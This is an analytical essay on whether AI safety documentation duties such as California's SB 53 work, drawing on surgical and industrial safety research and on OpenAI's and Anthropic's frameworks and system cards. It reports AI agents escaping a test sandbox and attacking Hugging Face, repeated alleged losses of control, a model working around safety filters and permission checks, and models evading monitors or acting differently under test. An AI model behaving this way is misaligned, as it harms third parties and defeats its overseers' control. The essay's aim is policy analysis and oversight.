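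His evidence that the extra layers achieve little is suggestive at best. A flat accident rate could mean that new rules are useless, or that they are offsetting new dangers. He cites a study in which construction experts rated written safety plans, record-keeping and emergency planning among the least worthwhile measures, but it measured opinions, not injuries. He also cites Finnish construction data from 1977 to 1991, in which lower rates of reported accidents went with higher rates of death (a correlation of −0.82). This suggests that a clean record can be a bad sign where workers are afraid to report bad news, though it doesn't show that paperwork causes deaths. A regulator of frontier AI could similarly mistake a developer's lack of reported incidents for evidence of safety.

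Safety researchers Andrew Rae and David Provan offer a more useful way to examine a particular duty in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019). They distinguish "safety work", the activities that organisations carry out in the name of safety, such as audits and risk assessments, from "the safety of work", the actual prevention of injury. An organisation can rarely prove that its work is safe, so it offers evidence of its safety work instead.

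Provan and Rae (2020) traced the steps by which a document might prevent an injury in a talk to Australian inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* When a company writes a statement of how to do a dangerous job, somebody has to read it, act differently because of it, and thereby change the conditions on site. The company may write it even if nobody will read it for that purpose, because an inspector or a client will ask to see it. Provan had come across a 26-page statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product.

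Regulators understandably check such documents, because conditions on site can be safe one day and dangerous the next, and inspectors can't watch all the time. Rae gave the example of roadside crews who maintain water systems. Even their own company has to phone the supervisor to find them, so the crew knows to expect a visitor before one arrives.

Rae and Provan's 2019 paper is a theoretical argument, however, and doesn't measure whether safety work prevents injuries. Provan, Rae and Dekker observed safety professionals at work for *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (2019). These professionals spent their effort mainly on administration, demonstrating safety to others and dealing with colleagues, and often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve. This is evidence of how they spent their time, but some of the tasks may still have prevented injuries.

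Provan and Rae told the inspectors that very little specific evidence links safety work to the safety of work, but that some of it certainly makes an important difference. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2020) argues that their field is stagnating for lack of empirical progress. The lack of evidence about most paperwork is no reason to assume that the paperwork fails.

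They also accept that safety work can be necessary even when it prevents no injuries, because an organisation has to convince outsiders that it is doing enough before they will let it operate. An AI law can have this purpose too. Legislators and customers can see what a developer has promised in a published safety framework, whether or not its engineers read it.

### What separates the duties that worked

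Some of these duties might have had better results than others because they differ in when people carry them out, how closely they concern a particular hazard, and what the person checking compliance looks at.

| Duty | When people use it | How specific it is | What checkers look at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, eight hospitals | During the operation | Named steps | Patients' outcomes and some safety steps | Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% |
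| Checklist, Ontario | During the operation | Named steps | Mainly hospitals' own reports of use | No clear fall in deaths |
| California safety rules, with inspections | During daily work | Mostly particular hazards | The workplace | 9.4% fewer injuries |
| California's written programmes | Mainly when writing or revising them | General | Often only the document | No clear statewide effect; fewer injuries after specific citations |
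| Pollution plans | When reviewing production | General; the plant sets its own goals | Plants' reported releases | Larger cuts in releases |
| Nimrod safety case | At sign-off | Hazards of one aircraft type | Mainly the process | A fatal hazard left unaddressed |

Carrying out a duty at the moment of danger seems helpful, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement and isn't always necessary. Ontario's surgical teams could still correct a mistake before the first cut, yet no clear improvement followed. Pollution plans worked even though managers wrote them well away from any spill. Naming the hazard isn't enough either. The Nimrod's safety case left risks open, including the fatal one, and nobody made sure that an engineer dealt with it.

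How compliance was checked fits the results better. Duties did well where someone inspected the workplace or measured the outcome, and badly where checkers relied on the file. Pollution plans fit this pattern because a regulator could see whether a plant's reported releases had fallen without reading its plan. The Copenhagen videos show how misleading a file can be about the checks it records.

This pattern comes from six cases that differ in many other ways, and no one has run a trial that varied only the method of checking. The federal inspection trial also shows that a workplace visit may bring only a small improvement. Still, the pattern matters for frontier AI, because a regulator that can't count catastrophes has to check the work itself. That would mean having someone independent try to get past the filters that a developer says stop dangerous requests, and rerunning the tests whose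 scores it reports.

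## What AI developers have done with their documentation duties

SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how developers behave under such laws. OpenAI's record is the most informative because a watchdog compared the company's promises with its later releases, and because an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company exposed a gap in the law.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

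OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The Preparedness Framework is its own policy for managing the most serious risks, and contains the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. The company published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the new document explains how its practices fit emerging legal requirements, and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

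OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53. The document is also the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires, and it covers the code's four named risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI defines three risk tiers for each of these except harmful manipulation.

In the lowest tier for loss of control, a model can finish complicated tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. A model in the second tier works about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, even by someone monitoring its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). In the top tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that people monitoring it can't be sure it isn't evading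 human control.

OpenAI left itself considerable discretion. It promises to use tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable". It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Its loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory, except those for risks related to AI self-improvement, in which a model helps to build more capable models. The published text also doesn't specify which safeguards apply to which tiers. The version the AI Office receives may contain more, since the EU code requires measurable tiers for all four risks.

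### The missing tiers

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, checked whether OpenAI had used the tiers. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported the results in September in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Since publishing the framework, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. None of these cards assigned a tier in any of the four categories.

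The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks, at least three times during 2026.

The missing tiers matter more for some risks than for others, because the system cards also contain ratings under the Preparedness Framework.

| Risk | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | Closest rating in the system cards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | Cybersecurity |
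| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Biology and chemistry |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | AI self-improvement, which covers only part of the risk |

Readers could infer roughly what information the tier would have provided for cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons closely resembles its "High" threshold, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. The published framework had no tier for manipulation.

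The gap is more serious for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover as a category. OpenAI did run relevant tests, however, on whether the model obeyed restrictions, deceived users and could evade a monitor. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about 50 pages to alignment (whether the model behaves as people intend) and monitorability (whether people could catch it if it didn't). The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, contributed their own evaluations.

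The second loss-of-control tier differs from the first largely in the model's ability to evade monitoring. OpenAI had therefore collected much of the evidence it needed to choose a tier, but it didn't publish a choice. Those 50 pages contain many results but no stated limit to compare them with, so readers have to decide for themselves which results matter most and whether the model has reached the next tier.

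OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was its foundation, and that the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements. This explains the structure of the system cards, but not where OpenAI assessed loss of control as a whole, since the Preparedness Framework has no such category.

The newer framework's wording gives OpenAI a better defence, because the company could argue that it wasn't yet practicable to assign an exploratory tier. But OpenAI also wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It promised to document the results of its assessments in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report California requires. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers privately or not at all.

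OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed its approach since. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, again rates capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. By early December there was no public sign that California had penalised OpenAI over the tiers. Even at the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, three would cost the company only $3 million.

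An earlier dispute also concerned the wording of OpenAI's own rules. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classified as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the model needed the extra safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed the model could not. The company admitted to Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

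OpenAI published its clarification of the safety rule alongside the model that the stricter reading would have constrained. Its reading may be correct, but that was a bad time to settle what the rule means, because a regulator can hardly enforce a promise that the developer can reinterpret at each release.

### A break-in outside the reporting rules

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack was an early test of whether SB 53 would bring a serious incident to California's attention.

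KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold. The incidents that developers must report include a loss of control that kills or injures someone and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not a break-in at another company in its own right.

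OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). So companies sometimes reveal embarrassing failures without a legal duty. But Hugging Face already knew about the attack and OpenAI couldn't count on keeping it secret, which makes its disclosure weaker evidence of openness. A developer whose agents escaped a test and harmed nobody outside the company would find it much easier to stay quiet.

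In August, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53, a law it had opposed as a bill. Constantin reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

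The amendment would probably have covered the July attack, but it might miss an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any files. The railway staff Le Coze describes made a similar correction after the Meudon fire, when they stopped locking carriage doors. A law meant to show a regulator where practice is drifting needs to cover near misses as well as repeats of the last accident. If developers have to report only deaths, injuries and the most serious deceptions, the regulator will learn little about the smaller failures that come first.

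The request could also serve OpenAI's interests, since OpenAI had already had to deal with the problem in public and a wider law would make its rivals spend money on the same precautions. A rule can help the company that asks for it and still make people safer, so OpenAI's possible benefit is no reason to reject the proposal.

### California's allegations

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two laws. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other is the law on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. SB 53 isn't in the heading, but it may still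 be part of the case, since the state can use a breach of another law to show that a business practice was unlawful.

The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company broke its internal policies and ignored or missed warning signs for weeks before the attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

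The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It accuses the company of refusing to provide details of all these incidents and of answering subpoenas mainly with public material and heavily redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. The count depends on what OpenAI and the state mean by losing control, and some of the incidents may have been trivial.

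If the figure is even roughly right, the state learned far more from an investigation than from SB 53's incident reports. Unlike an occasional report of a disaster, the 80 incidents would help show how OpenAI's margin was changing, especially if the company recorded what its agents tried to do and which defences stopped them.

The lawsuit also shows that published assurances can have consequences even when a company treats them as formalities, because a state can compare them with the company's conduct and sue it for misleading people. Developers may respond by keeping their promises or by promising less, in phrases such as "where appropriate and practicable".

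### Frameworks that comply without being safe

A framework can meet its legal requirements and still leave risks too high. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template to help developers comply, written for a hypothetical company, with blanks for the company's own choices. It draws mainly on the EU code, and the revised version of November 2025 also draws on SB 53. METR warns that it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels", or that it represents what METR would recommend if there were no regulatory requirements.

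The warning shows that people who know these documents well distinguish writing what the law requires from controlling the risk. It doesn't prove that a company could satisfy a regulator with an unsafe framework, because METR also cautions that the template may not fully comply with the rules. But a company could copy the template, fill in the blanks and have a respectable document before improving any safeguards.

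METR's template is more exact than OpenAI's framework in places. The August 2025 version includes a cyber tier for a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. OpenAI's second cyber tier begins when a model gives "substantial capability uplift" to small organisations. An outside tester could check METR's threshold with a set of suitable challenges, but would have to ask OpenAI what counts as substantial. However, METR warned in the same version that its suggested safeguards might not be enough for their tiers.

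In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, and who governs the process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

The researchers also calculated that a company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score only 52%. The most common gaps included a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a capability level at which the company would pause development, and a systematic search for unknown risks. Without the first two, a framework can describe extensive testing but not specify what result would make the company stop.

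These scores measure what companies wrote against a standard that the researchers chose. A company may have careful engineers despite a modest document, or it may ignore an impressive one, as the Copenhagen surgical teams sometimes did with their checklist. The study came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show what the law has changed. It may be most useful as a baseline for scoring the same companies again in a year or two, which would show whether legal duties had at least made the frameworks more complete.

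Developers' public documents are also weak on responsibility. Carlucci and colleagues found governance duties without a named owner, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a similar problem. It names the OpenAI companies responsible for compliance in the United States and the European Union, lists seven people or groups who can propose changes to the document, and puts the legal department in charge of that process. But it doesn't name an executive responsible for loss of control, and it refers readers to an appendix of the older Preparedness Framework for more about who decides on deployment. It therefore gives more detail about who maintains the document than about who would have to act if a model began to evade its monitors, though the company may well have made these responsibilities clear to its staff.

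### Changes that the duties probably caused

The same framework provides some of the best evidence that documentation duties have an effect. OpenAI's own policy had no category for loss of control, but the company wrote tiers for that risk in this framework, which it designed to satisfy requirements in California and the European Union. The EU code requires signatories to assess loss of control. Without the duty, OpenAI would probably not have published those tiers in May 2026.

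Other promises follow the rules closely. OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, with exceptions that match those in the EU code. It promises to reassess the framework at least once a year and to publish and justify material changes within 30 days, which is also California's deadline. It also promises to record the conditions under which its case for accepting a risk would no longer hold. Rasmussen wanted companies to keep checking that kind of assumption, but a promise to record the conditions doesn't mean that staff will check them.

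After California passed SB 53, METR also added a section to its template on reports about the risks of using models internally. OpenAI's framework covers some internal use too, where a model might get around oversight. Internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from internal testing, and a document written only for released models would not have covered that danger.

So far, these are changes to documents, and the missing tiers are a reason to doubt that they have always reached the people who decide on releases. The duty to publish didn't prevent the omission, but the Midas Project could identify it only because OpenAI had published a framework to compare with its system cards. If the policy had been private, neither the company's customers nor the state would have known that a promised assessment might be missing.

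Outside testing provides better evidence of an effect on an actual model, though it isn't clear that the law led to it. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes turning off the separate filters that block dangerous biological requests, to see whether the model would refuse without them. An early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to stop people obtaining dangerous biological material. Earlier models tested this way, such as GPT-6 Astra, had performed better. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

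Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have noticed anything wrong. Rasmussen worried about this kind of hidden decay in systems with layered defences. One defence had become much weaker, and the other concealed this until somebody tested them separately. SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and received the updated versions on 6 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A useful check had fitted into about three weeks and led to changes in the model as well as the documentation.

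OpenAI has since gone further. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would carry out assessments inside the company. The arrangements include a secure workspace on site, discussions with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors should be able to learn things that a reader of system cards can't. But the pilot is OpenAI's own, and it began after months of criticism, on the day California sued. Nobody can yet separate the influence of the documentation laws from that of the July attack, bad publicity or OpenAI's own concern about safety.

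OpenAI has also called for stronger documentation duties. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. It describes full safety cases as something to work towards, because developers can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. If a law required the structured documentation, developers would have to document a model's dangers while they could still change how they trained it. That would answer one criticism by Feakins and colleagues, that AI safety cases came too late. OpenAI has so far published only initial guidelines, so its proposal is better evidence of what it thinks useful than of what it does.

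### Whether better checking would fix the problem

Defenders of documentation duties can accept most of these failures and blame the box-ticking on a lack of checking. Evidence from surgery and industry gives this argument some support, since duties tended to work better when someone inspected the workplace or measured the result.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains SB 53 in similar terms. The law relies on developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, but gives government bodies the power to check their claims. The paper describes the law as a first step that should produce evidence for later policies. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The first year of SB 53 supports both recommendations. A non-profit noticed the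 missing tiers by reading public documents, and the state didn't receive a report of the Hugging Face attack under the law.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a fuller remedy, in which independent auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have secure access to non-public information. The paper argues that publishing more can't solve the problem by itself, because some important details are legitimately confidential and others need an expert to interpret them.

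The researchers distinguish four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems over a limited period. At the highest, they would check continuously, using methods that should still work if the company tried to deceive them. Levels like these would let a customer or regulator judge how far to trust a favourable audit. A week of interviewing staff and reading their files would justify less confidence than months of access to the models and the company's internal records.

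An auditor could have settled much of the dispute about OpenAI's tiers by asking to see the assessments for each model, and by asking who had approved them and why OpenAI had left them out of the system cards. If the company had judged a tier impracticable, there should have been a record of somebody making that decision before the release. An auditor would also have been more likely than the public to learn about the alleged 80 losses of control while they were happening.

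Auditors need access to the model as much as to the files. Heron, the invented model from the EU code example, solved 53 of 100 dangerous laboratory problems. Its developer added a safety margin of 10 and put it in tier 2, which began at 60. An auditor who read only the model report could confirm that the developer had applied the margin and tier correctly, but not that the test had shown everything Heron could do. An auditor who retested Heron with better methods might get it to solve 78 problems. With the same margin, its score would be 88, which would put it in tier 3, which began at 85.

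This kind of checking has its own problems. Few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them have worked for developers or hope to. A company may also choose and pay its auditors, which was one problem with the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. Auditors may learn to produce reassuring paperwork too. QinetiQ was an independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, and a fatal hazard still went unaddressed.

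Even an honest and capable auditor would be limited by what the developer had promised. The Midas Project argues that companies are writing inadequate standards for themselves as well as judging their own compliance. If a framework commits a company to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", the auditor can demand a reason for omitting a tier but may have to accept a weak reason. In Heron's case, the auditor could prove that the model belonged in tier 3 under the developer's own rules. If the developer had started tier 3 at 95, the same audit would have confirmed that Heron was in tier 2. The auditor would need independent evidence of how many correct answers make a model too dangerous to release in order to object to that threshold.

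## Whether the boundary of unacceptable AI risk can be found and measured

Rasmussen's strategy of making boundaries visible requires evidence of where the boundary lies, which an auditor also needs when objecting to a developer's threshold. Rasmussen thought engineers could locate the boundary for power stations and chemical plants. The equipment in such a plant limits how an accident can unfold, so an analyst can work out in advance which defences must function for safe operation, and staff can then check them. For less structured work, he wrote, identifying the boundary was "still a research issue".

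Most frontier AI development is less structured in this sense. Harm from a model can pass through a customer, a hacked server or a laboratory the developer has never heard of. But some AI risks are much easier to analyse than others, and Rasmussen's way of classifying hazards helps explain why.

### Three classes of hazard

Rasmussen classified hazards by how often accidents happen and how much damage each one does, because people learn to control each kind differently. Falls and cuts at work are frequent and small, so a safety manager can count injuries to see whether the workplace is getting safer. Ferry sinkings, air crashes and hotel fires are rarer and larger. Investigators study the latest one, and engineers use the findings to improve designs. A reactor meltdown would do too much damage for designers to wait and learn from a series of them, so they have to predict the risk from a model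 of how an accident would develop.

He drew a straight line through the three classes to show what a mature society seems to accept. Along that line, an accident that does 1,000 times as much damage has to be about 1,000 times as rare.

An AI catastrophe would belong in the same category as the meltdown. But prediction works best when the hazard is well defined and the system's structure limits how an accident can unfold. Some AI risks meet these conditions better than others.

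Biological weapons are a fairly well-defined hazard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, describes weapons production as a long process with many bottlenecks. Each bottleneck protects the public somewhat as a safety system in an industrial plant does, and an analyst can ask which ones a model would remove. But while engineers can test how often a plant's pumps fail, a developer can't measure how often would-be attackers fail at each step.

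Cyberattacks fall into all three classes. Small ones are common enough to count, and companies can repair their defences after a large one. An attack that shut down a country's power grid would be closer to a meltdown. Testers can also safely let a model attack a copy of real software and see whether it gets in, an advantage that biologists lack.

Loss of control fits Rasmussen's conditions worst. There is no agreed account of how a catastrophe would unfold, and the model may find a way around the defences. Developers can still learn from small failures. Anthropic monitored internal use and found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Learning from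 such incidents is similar to learning from crashes in aviation, but it helps only if later failures resemble the early ones.

### How a developer measures its position

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might use the AI model to cause harm and how. From this it derives a capability threshold, then chooses tests to represent that capability. The developer allows for what the tests might miss, and somebody then judges whether the AI model has crossed the threshold.

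METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve safety policies it surveyed, and most companies defined them in words rather than test scores. Microsoft argued in its policy that this approach offers flexibility while people are still learning how to assess the risks.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if it can do the job of one of the world's few leading specialists, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

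Neither definition contains a number, but Anthropic sets numerical levels for the automated tests that it considers notable. The first three tests below relate to CB-1 and the other two to CB-2.

| Test | Notable level | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
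| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Better than 75% of 57 human participants | Reached |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a basic use of a specialised AI model | Reached |

Even with these scores, Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether a model had crossed CB-1. It treated Mythos 5.1 as if it had and applied the corresponding safeguards. It also plans to drop the DNA test, the only one the model fell short on, because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work in a laboratory.

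The CB-2 decision went the other way. Mythos 5.1 reached the notable level on both tests, but Anthropic regards such tests as necessary, not sufficient, so it also asked experts to try planning an attack with the model's help. They rated its usefulness from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insight comparable to a world-leading expert's, a rating no expert has yet given any model. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The experts found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, proposed overly optimistic plans, and sometimes presented guesses as figures.

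Another, less reassuring exercise gave five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, 16 hours to devise a way of protecting crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This result bears directly on CB-2, which concerns whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely closed the gap, though the specialists still noticed technical details that the others missed. Five teams are too few to settle much, but it is unclear what result would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

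Mowshowitz (2026), who writes regularly about AI, made this complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about the successor model, which Anthropic released in November. Mowshowitz agreed that the new model had not crossed CB-2 but asked how high a number would have shown that it had. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Readers can't tell whether a rise to 30 days would mean that a model had crossed CB-2.

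OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, "Critical", is closer to something testers can observe. One way for a model to reach it is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level of ability in its unreleased model Astra.

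By 1 September OpenAI was sure. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

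A successful break-in is direct evidence of a dangerous ability, unlike a good score on virology questions. OpenAI still had to judge whether the systems Astra broke into counted as "many". A failure would have been much harder to interpret, because the testers might not have found the right way to use Astra.

### How a 12-point margin disappears

A single score can look much more certain than it is. In a hypothetical example, a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can solve 50% of a certain kind of task. The model solves 38 of the 100 tasks in the test, so it appears to be 12 percentage points below the threshold.

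If the 100 tasks are a random sample of that kind of task, the model might have done better or worse on another 100. The usual formula gives the size of this sampling error:

√(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 100) = 0.0485, or about 4.85 points

The upper 95% limit is 1.96 times this distance above the score:

38 + 1.96 × 4.85 = 47.5%

The testers may also have failed to draw out everything the model can do. Suppose the developer allows 5 points for that:

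47.5 + 5 = 52.5%

The apparent margin is gone. With the 5-point allowance, the best estimate is 43%, so the model is still more likely to be below the 50% threshold than above it. But the developer can no longer rule out that the model has crossed it. OpenAI was in the same position in early August.

The developer can reduce the sampling error by paying for more tasks. If the model solved 38% of 400 tasks, the upper limit would be 42.8%, or 47.8% with the allowance, and a small margin would reappear. But more tasks of the same kind can't correct an allowance that is too small. If better tools and instructions would have raised the model's score by 15 points rather than the 5 allowed for, its true ability is around 53% however many tasks the developer adds.

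Testers can shrink this hidden gap by giving the model more time and better tools. They can also remove its tendency to refuse, since a refusal can look like an inability. For much of its biological testing, Anthropic used a version trained without the usual safeguards, though even that version occasionally refused. The company also suspected that this version had worse scientific judgement than the one it was about to release, which slightly reduced its confidence in the result. Anthropic considers getting the best performance out of a model difficult and error-prone, even for experienced researchers.

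The design of a test can affect scores as much as chance does. Of two older models, Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on Anthropic's original virology questions, but trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 after Anthropic updated them. Anthropic sensibly treated these differences as meaningless. By the same reasoning, the difference between scoring 0.79 and 0.81 means little on a test with a notable level of 0.80.

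### From ability to harm

The calculation also assumed that the 50% threshold was correct. If a model becomes dangerous at 35%, the model in the example had crossed the boundary even without accounting for sampling error.

To choose the right percentage, the developer would have to connect a test score to a chance of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts AI with industries that define acceptable risk as a chance of harm. American aviation guidance sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. AI developers instead use capability as a stand-in for risk. Measuring capability shows that harm is possible, but often leaves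 out how many people would attempt it and what would stop them.

Suppose a developer tried to fill in the missing steps for biological misuse. It guesses that between 1 and 10 groups a year will seriously try to misuse its model, that 1% to 10% of them will get past the safeguards, and that 0.1% to 1% of those will then succeed in causing a disaster because of the model's help. Multiplying the low guesses and then the high ones gives the yearly chance of disaster:

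1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 100

Each guess spans only a factor of ten, but the result spans a factor of 1,000, from a tenth of the British nuclear limit to 100 times that limit. A disaster that could kill thousands should have a stricter limit than the nuclear one.

Measurement can narrow the range. If repeated attacks by testers showed that only 1% of groups would get past the safeguards, the top of the range would fall to 1 in 1,000. Similarly, Rasmussen pointed out that analyzing an industrial plant's risks becomes much simpler once the plant is running, because its operators can replace predictions about human performance with data. An AI developer can collect such data about its own filters and customers, but not about a terrorist group's laboratory skills.

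### Why the reading keeps changing

As models improve, tests become too easy to measure the limits of their abilities. A score of 100% shows that a model has at least the ability tested, but not how much more it has. Anthropic has stopped running many of its automated tests of AI research ability because recent models had beaten the best human results. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. The company called the result inconclusive, partly because the test had become too easy for models and partly because the targets were simulated people.

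Anthropic's threshold for AI research now depends largely on whether its models could replace its researchers and whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress. Doubling is hard to measure. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate from early November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. Like the score of 38 out of 100, the estimate has a central value below the threshold and an upper end well above it. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because Anthropic left many measurements it considered sensitive out of its public risk report.

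Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, its safety depends on how well its safeguards work, which is also uncertain. In tests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including filters and the power to ban accounts, so the refusal rate alone doesn't measure how much protection the whole system provides.

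Developers also adjust safeguards after release. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Many of the blocks had stopped harmless requests, so the 85% figure doesn't measure how much weaker the safeguards became. But a risk estimate made at launch was based on the earlier safeguards, so somebody needed to check whether it still held after the change.

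The boundary depends on what others do, as it did for the ferry at Zeebrugge, so it can move even if the developer changes nothing. A model that gives an attacker one missing piece of a plan becomes more dangerous when another company's model supplies the rest. A model can also become less dangerous, for instance if software companies use AI to fix the flaws it could have exploited.

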